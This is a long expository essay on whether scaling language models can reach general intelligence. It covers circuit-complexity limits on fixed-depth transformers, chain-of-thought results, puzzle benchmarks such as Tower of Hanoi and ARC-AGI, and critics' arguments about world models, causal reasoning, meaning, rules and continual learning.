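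The world of 2026 looks like a mixture. The blog Computational Complexity calls it "Optiland", where AI and other advances have brought most of the benefits people once expected from a proof that P = NP, but codes remain unbroken. In *How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?*, Fortnow suggests that models can handle the hard parts by assigning probabilities. For example, a language model cannot predict the next character of a randomly generated password, but it can learn that all the permitted characters are equally likely, and a person who had never seen the password could do no better.

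## What a network of fixed depth can compute

Training can succeed only if some setting of the network's parameters performs the task. Several theorems describe what a given design could do with the best possible parameters, however hard those are to find. Some of these are limits on transformers that no amount of training data can remove. Whether they also limit scaling depends mainly on whether the model must answer immediately or can write out intermediate steps first.

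### The universal approximation theorem

In 1989, George Cybenko proved a theorem about networks with one hidden layer, which others later generalized. Each unit in that layer computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the total. If the nonlinear function is continuous and not a polynomial, then for any continuous function of a fixed number of inputs, any bounded range of those inputs and any margin of error above zero, some such network approximates the function to within that margin everywhere in the range.

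This result is why Guerzhoy treats most claims about mechanisms missing from language models as claims about learnability. But the theorem gives no method for finding the weights, and the number of units may have to be enormous. The theorem also covers only a bounded range of inputs. Many networks use units that output their total when it is positive and zero otherwise. With one input, the graph of such a network is made of straight pieces. Five pieces can match x² to within 0.01 between 0 and 1, but extending the last piece to x = 10 gives 17.2 instead of 100. More units widen the range, but the graph of any finite network of this kind eventually becomes a straight line, and beyond that point its error in approximating x² grows without limit.

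In language, the length of the text is unbounded. A transformer uses the same parameters at every token, so one network can process ten tokens or ten thousand. But the number of layers stays the same however long the text is, and this limits what the network can compute.

### Why a single pass is shallow

A pass is the work a transformer does to produce one token. In each layer, every position in the text takes a weighted average of information from the positions before it (called attention), then processes the result separately. All positions do this at the same time, which makes transformers quick to train on GPUs. It also means that a network with 100 layers has 100 steps per pass in which one result can build on another, however long the text is.

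Complexity theorists study this kind of computation with circuits, which are networks of simple gates. A circuit's depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. A threshold gate outputs 1 if at least a set number of its inputs are 1. TC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits of threshold gates can solve when their depth stays fixed as the input length n grows, and their number of gates grows no faster than a fixed power of n. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that a transformer can solve only problems in TC⁰ in one pass if the number of bits in each of its numbers grows no faster than log n. About log n bits are enough to number every position in the input, so a million positions need about 20 bits. The main reason for the result is that threshold circuits can add up any quantity of numbers in a fixed depth, so they can simulate each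 layer of attention.

This theorem alone does not prove that any practical task is impossible for a network of fixed depth. As Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024) note in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, nobody has proved that even one problem in P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time, lies outside TC⁰. Showing that these networks cannot do a particular task therefore requires assuming a conjecture. One such conjecture is that TC⁰ differs from NC¹, the class of problems solvable by circuits whose gates have two inputs each and whose depth may grow with log n. For solving systems of linear equations, the conjecture is that TC⁰ differs from P. Researchers widely believe both conjectures.

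*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves a limit that does not depend on an unproven conjecture. Real hardware stores each number in a fixed number of bits, such as 16, however long the text is. If a transformer's precision is constant in this way and it rounds after every addition, one pass can solve only problems in a smaller class, AC⁰. Mathematicians have proved that AC⁰ does not include parity, the task of deciding whether a string contains an odd number of 1s. So no transformer of this kind can decide parity in one pass for strings of every length.

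All these results apply to inputs above some length, and the theorems do not give that length for any actual model. Merrill and Sabharwal add that their negative results concern exact solutions and that their model does not cover transformers that read their own output, as chatbots do.

### Five cups and n swaps

Suppose five cups, A to E, stand in a row, and each instruction swaps the cups in two positions:

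| Instruction | Arrangement afterwards |
|---|---|
| Start | A B C D E |
| Swap positions 1 and 3 | C B A D E |
| Swap positions 3 and 5 | C B E D A |
| Swap positions 2 and 4 | C D E B A |

The cups problem is to say where cup A is after n swaps. A person who can keep track finds this easy, but it is among the hardest problems in NC¹, in the sense that a very shallow circuit can translate any other problem in that class into a cups problem. If one transformer could answer correctly in a single pass for every n, TC⁰ would equal NC¹, contrary to the conjecture that they differ.

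Five is the smallest number of cups for which the problem can't be broken down into stages of counting. With two cups, a network only needs to know whether the number of swaps is odd or even, so it can count them in any order. Problems with three or four cups also break down into stages of counting, but the 120 possible arrangements of five cups do not.

Scaling helps here because larger models usually have more layers. Two successive rearrangements are equivalent to a single one, so a network can combine neighbouring instructions in pairs. That turns 1,024 swaps into 512 rearrangements, then 256, and so on until one is left after ten rounds. A million swaps take 20 rounds. A deeper network can therefore handle far longer sequences, although the theorem rules out one fixed network that works for every n.

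Even a shallow network can track the arrangement if it writes down each step. Each row of the table depends only on the row above it and one instruction, so a model that writes out the arrangement after each swap needs only a small, fixed amount of computation per step. Li and colleagues trained small transformers on random sequences of rearrangements. The models solved the task when they wrote out the steps, but without them accuracy was mostly about 20 percent, the rate expected from guessing among five possibilities. In other runs, the models had to predict the intermediate arrangements during training but could not read them back. These models also mostly stayed at chance, so the extra information in training does not explain the improvement.

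Some neural networks do not have this limit. Merrill and colleagues found that a simple recurrent network, which reads one token at a time and updates a memory, learns the task with a single layer. But they proved that popular state-space models such as Mamba, which look recurrent, stay within TC⁰ as transformers do. A network that updates its memory strictly one token at a time cannot process a whole training text in parallel. Merrill and Sabharwal call this the parallelism tradeoff and suggest that it may be an inherent weakness of scaling, since any design parallel enough to train at massive scale probably has similar limits. Researchers are looking for compromises. *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (2026), for instance, uses the five-object task to test transformers with an added feedback mechanism that takes up 7 percent of the parameters.

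A model can fail a task of this type for reasons other than its fixed depth. *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?* (Liu and Lee, 2026) tested models on videos of three identical cups or cards changing places five times. Every existing model tested, including Gemini 3 Pro, scored close to the one-third expected from guessing. Liu and Lee also trained a model to write out each object's path, and it scored above 90 percent. They connect the failures to the circuit theorems, but the hardness result requires at least five objects and arbitrarily many swaps, and accuracy had already dropped sharply after one swap. Some models wrote out a sequence of moves that followed logically but had not happened in the video, so their problem was seeing the swaps.

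### How many written steps are enough

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how a transformer's power grows with the number of tokens it may write before answering:

| Tokens written for an input of length n | What the transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Only problems solvable with about log n bits of memory, so at most a little more |
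| About n | Everything that a machine with a fixed number of states can do, including the cups task |
| Up to a fixed power of n | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |

A transformer can imitate t steps of a Turing machine by writing t tokens. It can therefore run any program, given enough tokens and numbers precise enough to keep track of them all. Conversely, a Turing machine can imitate the transformer in roughly t² + n² steps, where n is the length of the input.

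Li and colleagues proved a similar result for constant precision. With T written steps, a transformer can compute whatever a circuit with T gates can. For each new token, the model looks up the two earlier values that feed one gate, combines them and writes down the gate's output, which later steps can use. The method depends on each result going back into the input. This would explain an earlier finding that models do no better when they write a row of dots instead of real steps.

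These theorems also rely on idealisations. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction uses a simplified form of attention and slightly changes how numbers are rescaled between layers. Li and colleagues allow different parameters for each input length. Both results show that suitable parameters exist, but not that training will find them. Written steps also take time, because the model has to produce them one after another. At 100 tokens a second, a model that used only one token per swap would need almost three hours for a million swaps.

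### The argument in "Hallucination Stations"

Sikka and Sikka (2025), in *Hallucination Stations*, count operations instead of layers. They assume that a language model performs about N² × d operations on a prompt of N tokens, whatever the task, where d is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token. They conclude that if the prompt contains a task that takes n³ operations or more, for some n smaller than N, the model "will unavoidably hallucinate". They also apply this to agents built on language models, and argue that one agent generally can't check another's work on such a task.

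The amount of work in a pass is fixed for a given prompt length. A model with about 3 billion parameters took a measured 109,243,372,873 operations on any 17-token prompt. Attention accounts for very little of that. Two operations per parameter per token come to about 109 billion, while attention's N² × d term, where N is the number of tokens and d is the model's dimension, is less than a million in each layer. For very long prompts, the N² term dominates.

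A model that has to answer in one token cannot be reliably right about a problem that needs more computation than one pass provides. But the theorem is wrong about how the computation a task needs compares with the length of the prompt, N. One of its examples is multiplying two n-by-n matrices, which takes n³ multiplications by the usual method. A prompt that lists both matrices contains at least 2n² tokens, so N² is at least 4n⁴, which is more than n³. For 100-by-100 matrices, the theorem's own formula gives the model at least 400 million operations for a task that takes 1 million.

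Another example is listing every string of k tokens. The list is exponentially long, but the model does a new pass for each token, so its total work grows with the length of the answer. Their argument about checking assumes that confirming the shortest route in the travelling salesman problem means comparing it with every other route. As the previous section described, people have found exact solutions for tens of thousands of cities, which would be impossible if they had to compare every route.

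Sikka and Sikka doubt that reasoning models escape the limits of fixed depth, partly because each step still has the same limited complexity. The chain-of-thought theorems rebut this, since each step needs to do only a little work if the next step can use its result. Sikka and Sikka also argue that the number of tokens a model may write is far too small for many complex tasks. They are right about tasks that need exponentially many steps, but those are infeasible for ordinary computers too. For other tasks, developers can raise the token limit.

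A simpler way around the limit is to let the model use tools. It can write a short program and have a computer run it, and the model's own operations then no longer bound the computation. The theorem is therefore false as a claim about every agent built on a language model. Sikka and Sikka themselves write that several models working together "can obviously achieve higher abilities" and that composite systems may reduce the problem.

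### Apple's puzzles

Sikka and Sikka cite an experiment by researchers at Apple as evidence that reasoning models reach a limit. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested models on four kinds of puzzle that can be made gradually harder. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The other puzzles involved swapping rows of checkers, ferrying pairs of people across a river under certain restrictions, and rearranging stacks of blocks. The researchers tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's models with and without long reasoning, along with OpenAI's o3-mini. Most models could write up to 64,000 tokens, and every model attempted each puzzle size 25 times.

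Models without long reasoning did as well as the reasoning models or better on the easiest puzzles, but the reasoning models did better on those of medium difficulty. Both kinds solved none of the hardest. In the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks. In the river puzzle, they mostly failed with only three pairs of people, a version that takes 11 crossings to solve. As the puzzles approached the difficulty at which accuracy collapsed, the models wrote less reasoning. Giving them the solution procedure made little difference.

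Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment written largely by the AI model Claude Opus, objected that many of the failures came from the design of the test. A tower of n disks needs at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, and each move takes about 10 tokens to write:

| Disks | Moves | Tokens needed | Chance of a perfect answer if each move is right 99.9% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
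| 5 | 31 | 310 | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 2% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | practically zero |

A model limited to 64,000 tokens could not write out a solution for 13 or more disks, even if it could work out the moves. Lawsen also pointed out that the river puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs with a boat that holds three. When Lawsen instead asked for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, several models answered with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran only a few trials.

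Both objections were right, and the revised Apple paper drops the towers of more than 12 disks and the impossible river crossings. But neither explains the collapse at eight disks, where a solution needs about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen acknowledges this and suggests that models choose to stop early, since some wrote that they would leave out the rest to keep the answer from getting too long. Shojaee and colleagues reply that the models typically made illegal moves within the first 100 of the 1,023 moves for ten disks, which stopping early does not explain. They also consider the programs weak evidence, because the standard solution is probably in the training data.

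The circuit theorems don't explain the collapse either, because choosing the next move is easy at every stage and the models could write their moves down. A more likely cause is that errors build up. In *A model of errors in transformers* (2026), researchers asked models for the first moves of a ten-disk puzzle with the disks relabelled at random, and accuracy fell along the curve they expected if small errors accumulate. The table shows how a small error rate can ruin a long answer. A constant error rate doesn't fully explain the collapse, because a model that solved five disks 97 percent of the time should still solve eight disks fairly often. The error rate probably rises as the answer gets longer.

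Small networks trained on the Tower of Hanoi puzzle show a similar gap between accuracy on single steps and accuracy on whole solutions. In *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025), Mamba models trained on up to eight disks got at least 99.75 percent of individual tokens right on 12 disks, but their success at solving the whole puzzle varied with the random starting point of training.

Later models also failed on harder puzzles. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on nine puzzles. Accuracy often dropped by more than 50 percent beyond some level of difficulty. They take abrupt drops as a sign of pattern matching because they expect genuine reasoning to decline gradually. Yet in their own formula for the chance of success, every additional move multiplies the risk, so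 the formula also produces a sharp fall in the Tower of Hanoi, where each extra disk doubles the number of moves. These models predate GPT-6 Astra and the other leading systems of late 2026, so the thresholds may well have moved.

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) completed a 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. They used relatively small models without long reasoning. Each model call handled one move, and an outside program passed the position on to the next call. For every move, the program collected answers until one led each of the others by a set number of votes, and it discarded answers that showed signs of confusion, such as a faulty format. If each answer is right 99 percent of the time and errors are independent, a lead of four votes leaves about one wrong move in 96 million, so a million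 moves have about a 99 percent chance of being perfect. The researchers had already divided the task into steps, so the experiment tested how reliably models can carry out a plan but not whether they can devise one.

### Whether extra steps count as scaling

The TC⁰ and AC⁰ limits apply to a single pass. A model that writes intermediate steps before it answers is still limited by time and memory, and it can't solve uncomputable problems, but the same is true of every computer. These limits would rule out AGI only if matching people required exceeding them, and the arguments about fixed depth give no reason to think it does.

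Writing out intermediate steps requires no new architecture, learning rule or data source. The same transformer runs for longer, and ordinary training text already contains worked solutions to imitate. In the strictest sense the steps are not part of scaling, because they come after training, when someone uses the model. Developers also use reinforcement learning to make models reason at length, and a critic who does not count this as scaling could argue that pretraining alone does not teach a model to use its steps well. The circuit theorems do not address that claim, because it is about learnability.

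Other ways around the single-pass limit depart further from scaling. Meyerson and colleagues relied on an outside program, so their system is more than a language model. Some researchers instead run the same layers repeatedly on the model's internal numbers before it writes anything. According to *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025), such looped transformers can do any deterministic computation that a chain of thought can do in the same number of rounds. Looping is a small change of architecture, but if AGI needs it, scaling alone is not enough.

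## Abilities said to need more than scale

Even if some setting of a network's parameters would match human intelligence, training might never find it. Most sceptics give a specific reason to expect this. They name an ability that people have and argue that larger models and more data won't supply it. Their arguments share one form:

1. General intelligence needs X.
2. Scaling alone cannot produce X.
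3. So scaling alone cannot produce general intelligence.

Some critics argue that general intelligence requires an ability X, that scaling cannot produce X, and that scaling is therefore not enough. The conclusion follows only if X means the same thing in both premises, and often it doesn't. If X is a performance, such as predicting what will happen if someone pushes a vase off a table, it is usually safe to say that general intelligence requires it, but tests can refute the claim that scaling cannot produce it. If X is a mechanism, such as a module that simulates falling vases, scaling may well never produce it, but the critic must then show that nothing else could do its job.

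| Candidate for X | Leading advocate | Why scaling supposedly cannot produce it |
|---|---|---|
| World models | Yann LeCun | Text contains too little about how the physical world behaves |
| Causal reasoning | Judea Pearl | Observations do not determine the effects of actions |
| Meaning | Emily Bender and Alexander Koller | Text contains words but not the things they refer to |
| Rules | Gary Marcus | Networks generalise only to cases close to their examples |
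| Learning from few examples | François Chollet | More training data raises skill without making learning more efficient |
| Learning after deployment | Richard Sutton | A model's parameters stop changing when training ends |

Tests of existing models are weaker evidence about the second premise than they look. A larger model might succeed where the tested one failed, and any success may be due to reinforcement learning or tools rather than scale.

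### World models

A system with a world model can predict events and the results of its own actions. In 2022 LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, published a plan for machines that would learn such models mainly by watching. He argued that a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours because the teenager already knows a great deal about moving objects and doesn't need to drive off a cliff to find out what would happen.

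LeCun also had a technical reason to think that the methods behind language models would not carry over to video. A language model can assign a probability to every possible next token, but a video has far too many possible next frames to do the same. If a ball is equally likely to roll left or right, a network that minimises its average squared error in each pixel will predict a half-faded ball on both sides, which never happens. LeCun proposed predicting an abstract summary of the next frame instead, leaving out unpredictable details. This would change the learning rule, so his claim is about the limits of scaling alone.

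Researchers at Meta reported in 2025 that this approach works in practice. They trained a model called V-JEPA 2 on over a million hours of video and then on about 62 hours of robot recordings. It could plan how to pick up and move objects in laboratories that were not in its training data. LeCun has since left Meta to found a company that builds such systems, and he still holds that language models will not reach human-level intelligence. But the success of his method is not evidence that language models cannot reach it.

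Two of his supporting arguments imply things that aren't true. The first is that if each token carries a small, fixed risk of error, a long answer is almost certain to go wrong, by the same arithmetic as in the Tower of Hanoi. But leading models often write correct answers of thousands of tokens, so errors must be very rare, or models must be able to repair them. The second is that a four-year-old has taken in about 10^14 bytes through the eyes, as much as the largest collections of text contain. But people blind from birth are as intelligent as anyone else, so vision can't be necessary, although touch and movement might be.

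The premise that general intelligence needs some kind of world model has good support. Jonathan Richens and colleagues proved in 2025 that, in a simplified setting, any agent that can reliably achieve a wide range of distant goals must contain a predictive model of its environment. They showed how to recover this model from the agent's choices. For example, the agent could be offered a choice between the goal that a lever works in more than k of its next n pulls and the goal that it works in at most k. The value of k at which the agent changes its choice reveals how reliable it takes the lever to be. The theorem applies regardless of training method, so anyone who accepts that a system performs well enough on such goals must also accept that it has a world model.

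Whether prediction alone produces such models is less clear. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello, without showing it a board. They could still read the contents of almost every square from the network's internal activations. When they edited those activations to change a piece, the model's predictions changed to match the edited board, so it was using this representation to predict moves.

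In 2024, Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on directions for taxi rides in New York. The models nearly always gave legal turns, but the street map implied by their routes contained streets that don't exist. Closing 1 percent of the real streets cut one model's success rate from nearly 100 percent to 67 percent. In 2025, the same researchers trained a transformer that accurately predicted the orbits of planets. When they adapted it to predict forces, its predictions did not follow Newton's law of gravity, and the laws they implied differed between samples of solar systems.

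A network can therefore predict familiar cases accurately and still have a faulty model of the world. However, these networks were small and had narrow training data, so the results are weak evidence about the limits of large ones. In the taxi experiment, training on random wandering through the city produced a better map than training on efficient routes, which suggests that the variety of the data matters as well as the amount.

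Large systems of 2026 show stronger signs of world models. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra worked out the mechanics of unfamiliar games and wrote them as logical rules in its own shorthand. *FlowBench* (2026) contains spatial questions about a scene after something moves, so the right answer may differ from what the original picture shows. On questions such as which object is closer to another, Astra scored 94.2 percent and people scored 87.2 percent. On questions such as how many objects are within a certain distance, Astra scored 85.6 percent and people scored 71.3 percent. The comparison is rough because the people and the models answered different subsets of the questions.

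The gap in world models has clearly narrowed, but it is hard to say how much scale contributed. The models in *FlowBench* had no special module for geometry, which counts against the idea that spatial reasoning needs one. *FlowBench* notes that its test cannot separate the effects of scale, data and other factors.

### Causal reasoning

Pearl divides questions about causes into three levels: association (what tends to go with what), intervention (what would happen if someone intervened), and counterfactuals (what would have happened if the past had been different). He argued in 2018 that learning systems of the time were limited to the first level because they only fitted patterns in data.

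The same recovery figures can come from a drug that helps or one that harms. Suppose 100 patients took a drug and 75 recovered, while another 100 did not take it and 25 recovered. In world A, all the patients were equally ill and the drug helped. In world B, doctors gave the drug only to the 100 patients with mild cases, all of whom would have recovered without it. The other 100 had severe cases, and none of them would have recovered with the drug.

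| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Recovered among the 100 who took the drug | 75 | 75 |
| Recovered among the 100 who did not | 25 | 25 |
| Would recover if all 200 took it | 150 | 75 |
| Would recover if nobody took it | 50 | 125 |

Suppose a drug helps patients in world A and harms them in world B, yet the records of who took it and who recovered are identical in both. Records of a million more patients would not help anyone tell which world they were in. Elias Bareinboim and colleagues proved a general version of this result, called the causal hierarchy theorem. For almost all systems of causes, observations are not enough to answer some questions about interventions, and experiments are not enough to answer some questions about what would have happened under different circumstances. A system chosen at random has zero probability of being an exception.

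Pearl's second premise would be true of a model that learned only from passive records like these, but text also includes the results of interventions. One example is the sentence "when doctors assigned the drug at random, fewer patients recovered." A language model can learn from it without carrying out the trial, just as a medical student can. Pearl granted in a 2023 interview that the restriction no longer holds if the training text includes answers at the higher levels.

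Critics can reply that a model may recite causal facts without being able to work out new ones. Matej Zečević and colleagues called such systems "causal parrots" in 2023. The best test is a causal system that nobody has described, where the model has to experiment. Also in 2023, Andrew Lampinen and colleagues found that agents trained only to imitate recorded experiments could then experiment successfully with causes they had not met in training. The games of ARC-AGI-3 also test this ability, because players have to press buttons to find out what each one does.

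The theorem applies to people too. A doctor with only the patient records could not tell world A from world B, so a machine that cannot do so is no worse than a person in this respect. The gap in causal reasoning has narrowed partly because models have read more reports of experiments and partly because developers now let them act. Acting gives models a new source of data, so that part of the progress did not come from scaling alone.

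### Meaning without reference

Bender and Koller (2020) imagine two people on separate desert islands who send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows nothing about life on land, but it learns the patterns in the messages so well that it can cut the cable and impersonate one of them. This works for small talk. Then a bear attacks the other islander, who asks how to fight it off with only some sticks. Bender and Koller argue that the octopus could not give useful advice, because it has never connected the words "bear" and "stick" to anything.

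They claim that text alone will not give a learner a usable picture of the world. Guerzhoy counts this as a claim about learnability. They also make the category error argument from the first section, that a system trained only on form cannot in principle learn meaning, which they define as a relation between words and something outside language.

The learnability claim has held up poorly. Bender and Koller gave GPT-2, a 2019 model with up to 1.5 billion parameters, the message about the bear and sums such as three plus five, and it did poorly on both. Models now handle such requests easily. For sums, much of the improvement came from scale. GPT-3 had nearly the same design as GPT-2, and its developers reported in 2020 that the version with 175 billion parameters added two-digit numbers without error, while the version with 13 billion was right only about half the time. The octopus also had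 only two people's messages to learn from, whereas a language model has probably been trained on survival manuals and news reports of bear attacks.

Text can also be expected to teach something about the world, because the easiest way to account for millions of descriptions of London may be to learn roughly where things in London are. A learner biased towards compact explanations might therefore arrive at a map. In 2021 William Merrill and colleagues studied what a learner could infer from statements that two expressions are equal. If every expression always has the same value, such statements can be enough for the learner to reproduce the meanings. If values depend on context, as the values of variables in a computer program do, the task can be uncomputable. But this result concerns the worst case over a whole class of languages, and it does not show that English is one of the hard ones.

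The claim about meaning in principle is different, because no test score could refute it. Even if it is true, one would still have to show that matching people across cognitive tasks requires meaning in this sense. The octopus's failure was supposed to show this. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill replied in 2022 that much of a word's meaning is its role among other concepts. People understand "unicorn" and "justice", for example, without being able to point at either.

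In 2022, Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick found some evidence that text-only models can learn to connect words to a space from a few examples. They gave the models examples that linked words such as "left" to positions in a small grid. The largest model could often work out the other directions, even in grids that the researchers had rotated. It had apparently already learned from text how the directions relate to each other. Leading models now also learn from images, but images are a new source of data, so adding them goes beyond scaling on text.

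### Rules and composition

Marcus has argued since the 1990s that neural networks lack rules with variables, such as "for any x, the answer is x". His clearest example is a network that learns to copy binary numbers but sees only even ones, which all end in 0. If the network has a separate output for each digit, the output for the last digit learns to always give 0, so the network copies 0111 (seven) as 0110 (six). Training on more even numbers will not teach it to copy a final 1.

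The argument is correct for that network and those data. It doesn't extend to neural networks in general, because the result depends on the separate outputs. A transformer applies the same parameters at every position, so it can learn how to copy a digit from the other positions and apply that to the last one. It might still not learn this, since "the last digit is always 0" also fits the data.

In 2018 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni ran the best-known experiment on this problem, training networks to turn commands such as "walk twice" into sequences of actions. The networks got almost all new commands right when these were similar to the ones in training. But networks that had seen "jump" only on its own during training got about 1 percent of commands such as "jump twice" right, though a child would find these commands easy.

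Two later solutions changed how the model was trained or prompted. In 2023 Lake and Baroni trained a standard transformer on a long series of small made-up languages, so that it had to practise combining new words. It became about as accurate as people at following instructions in an invented language, but it still failed when the output had to be longer than any it had seen. In 2022 Denny Zhou and colleagues gave a large pretrained model 14 examples of how to break a command into simpler ones. It then got at least 99 percent of the long commands right, compared with 16 percent for ordinary chain-of-thought prompting. Neither solution used a special module for rules, but both needed something besides more training of the original kind. The prompting also relied on a large pretrained model, so its success depended on scale as well as method.

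Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, calls it "extraordinarily vindicating" that OpenAI's Astra builds symbolic models of the world, as he had long recommended. He doubts that the ability is robust and notes that little is known about how the system works. His reaction supports the premise that general intelligence needs symbols. Astra weakens the other premise, that symbols need a different design, only if it learned to use them in training, without special machinery built in by OpenAI. In that case, scaling plus reinforcement learning would have produced them.

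Symbolic programs can be much cheaper to run than neural networks. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger describe a program with no neural network that scores 13.33 percent on the public puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, at $0.000035 per puzzle. Combined with the neural system that won the 2025 competition, it scored 31.53 percent on the competition leaderboard. They take this as evidence that the two approaches work better together than either does alone. This is a good argument about efficiency, but neither score establishes a limit on what larger neural networks can do.

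### Learning from few examples

Each puzzle in the first version of Chollet's ARC-AGI tests, from 2019, shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The rules draw on ideas that small children have, such as objects, counting and symmetry. Every puzzle has a different rule, so memorising old answers doesn't help much. Solim LeGris and colleagues found in 2024 that people averaged 64 percent on the public evaluation puzzles.

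For several years this test was good evidence for the sceptics. ARC Prize, which runs the test, reported that scores rose only from zero for GPT-3 in 2020 to 5 percent for GPT-4o in 2024, despite an enormous increase in pretraining. In December 2024 a preview of OpenAI's o3, which had learned to reason at length through reinforcement learning, scored 75.7 percent, and 87.5 percent with 172 times as much computation per puzzle. Scaling up pretraining achieved little on this test by itself, but o3 was also built on a large pretrained model and had trained on some of the public puzzles.

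Very small models can also do surprisingly well. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a transformer from scratch in an hour and a half on one consumer graphics card. It learned from only about 1,000 puzzles, including the worked examples in the evaluation puzzles but not their answers. It scored 44 percent on ARC-AGI-1 but only 7 percent on ARC-AGI-2. Unlike an ordinary language model, which answers with fixed parameters, it trains on the test's own examples before answering.

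ARC-AGI-2 appeared in 2025 with the same format but rules that are harder to combine. At least two people had solved each puzzle within two attempts, and the average participant scored about 60 percent. According to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), the best entry in the 2025 competition scored 24.03 percent on the private puzzles, and Yi-Chia Chen won in 2026 with 91.25 percent. The winning entries can run offline, so they do not rely on the largest commercial models. A model trained from scratch with only 76 million parameters reached 35.69 percent on the public leaderboard.

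ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* describes the first two versions of ARC-AGI as tests of passive reasoning. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of turn-based games without instructions. Players must explore, work out the goal and the rules, and plan ahead. People can solve all of the games, and a system's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of the levels.

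The scores depend heavily on what a model can remember between moves. In ARC Prize's standard setup, the model can keep notes that it chooses to write. In the other setup, which uses software from the model's developer, the model also keeps its earlier reasoning, and the software condenses long histories:

| Model | Standard setup | Developer's setup |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
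| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

GPT-6 Astra's run cost about $26,000 in the standard setup and $19,000 in the developer's setup. More reasoning often made the standard runs cheaper because the model needed fewer moves. The run at medium effort, for example, cost $48,000 and scored only 38.6 percent.

OpenAI had found a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the model solved all six levels of a game in which no model on the leaderboard had got past the first. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) reports that its overall score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, while it produced a sixth as much output. The official software at the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every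 move and eventually dropped its older moves too.

The difference shows that changing a model's memory, with the same parameters, can matter as much as using a new model. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, goes too far in concluding from it that the surrounding software deserves the credit. Remembering one's own reasoning does not reveal the rules of a game, and a person who forgot the reason for every move would also play badly. The gap in learning from few examples has nearly closed on these tests, and most of the traceable progress came from new methods.

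Some evidence suggests that scale also improves learning efficiency. The 2020 paper on GPT-3 found that larger models gained more from a few examples in the prompt, although nobody had trained them specifically for this. So scaling can improve efficiency, but whether it can improve it enough remains open.

### Learning after deployment

In 2025, in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel and an essay with David Silver, Sutton argued more broadly that language models learn what people would say rather than what will happen. In his view, a model without a goal in the world cannot check whether its actions were right, and unexpected events do not change it. Sutton and Silver want agents that learn from long streams of their own experience. One of their examples is Google DeepMind's mathematics system AlphaProof, which started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and then produced 100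 million more through reinforcement learning.

It is debatable whether general intelligence needs such learning. After brain surgery in 1953, Henry Molaison could no longer form lasting memories of facts and events, but he still scored above average on intelligence tests. But people need to keep learning to hold most jobs, and scaling in the strict sense can't supply this ability (see the section on definitions).

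Developers have mostly worked around the limit with written notes, searchable records and longer contexts. Faisal reports that Alexis Fox and co-authors won a prize for giving a model a complete history of its observations and actions, which it could search with code. These methods work well for facts and rules, which are easy to write down, but may work less well for skills. Someone who had to relearn juggling every morning from yesterday's notes would never become good at it. Updating the model's parameters during use could solve this, but training a network on new material tends to damage what it has already learned.

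Sutton's complaint about goals applies less to models that developers also train with reinforcement learning, but much of that learning still happens before release. The gap has therefore narrowed more for remembering within a project than for lasting improvement through practice, and new methods account for most of the change.

### Easy questions and visual perception

Progress has also been uneven. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. One question shows coffee mugs and asks how many in the foreground have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions come in families of four similar ones, so the researchers can check whether a model that gets one right also gets the others right.

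On Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam, a test of easy questions, the five best models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try. They averaged 85.8 percent when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and related questions. The highest consistent score was GPT-6.2 Astra's 92.4 percent (Faisal 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). Part of the drop is arithmetic, since a model that is right 97 percent of the time on independent questions gets four in a row right only 89 percent of the time. The exam also includes an original question only if at least one of five earlier models got it wrong at least once in four tries, so the scores are lower than they would be on a random sample of easy questions.

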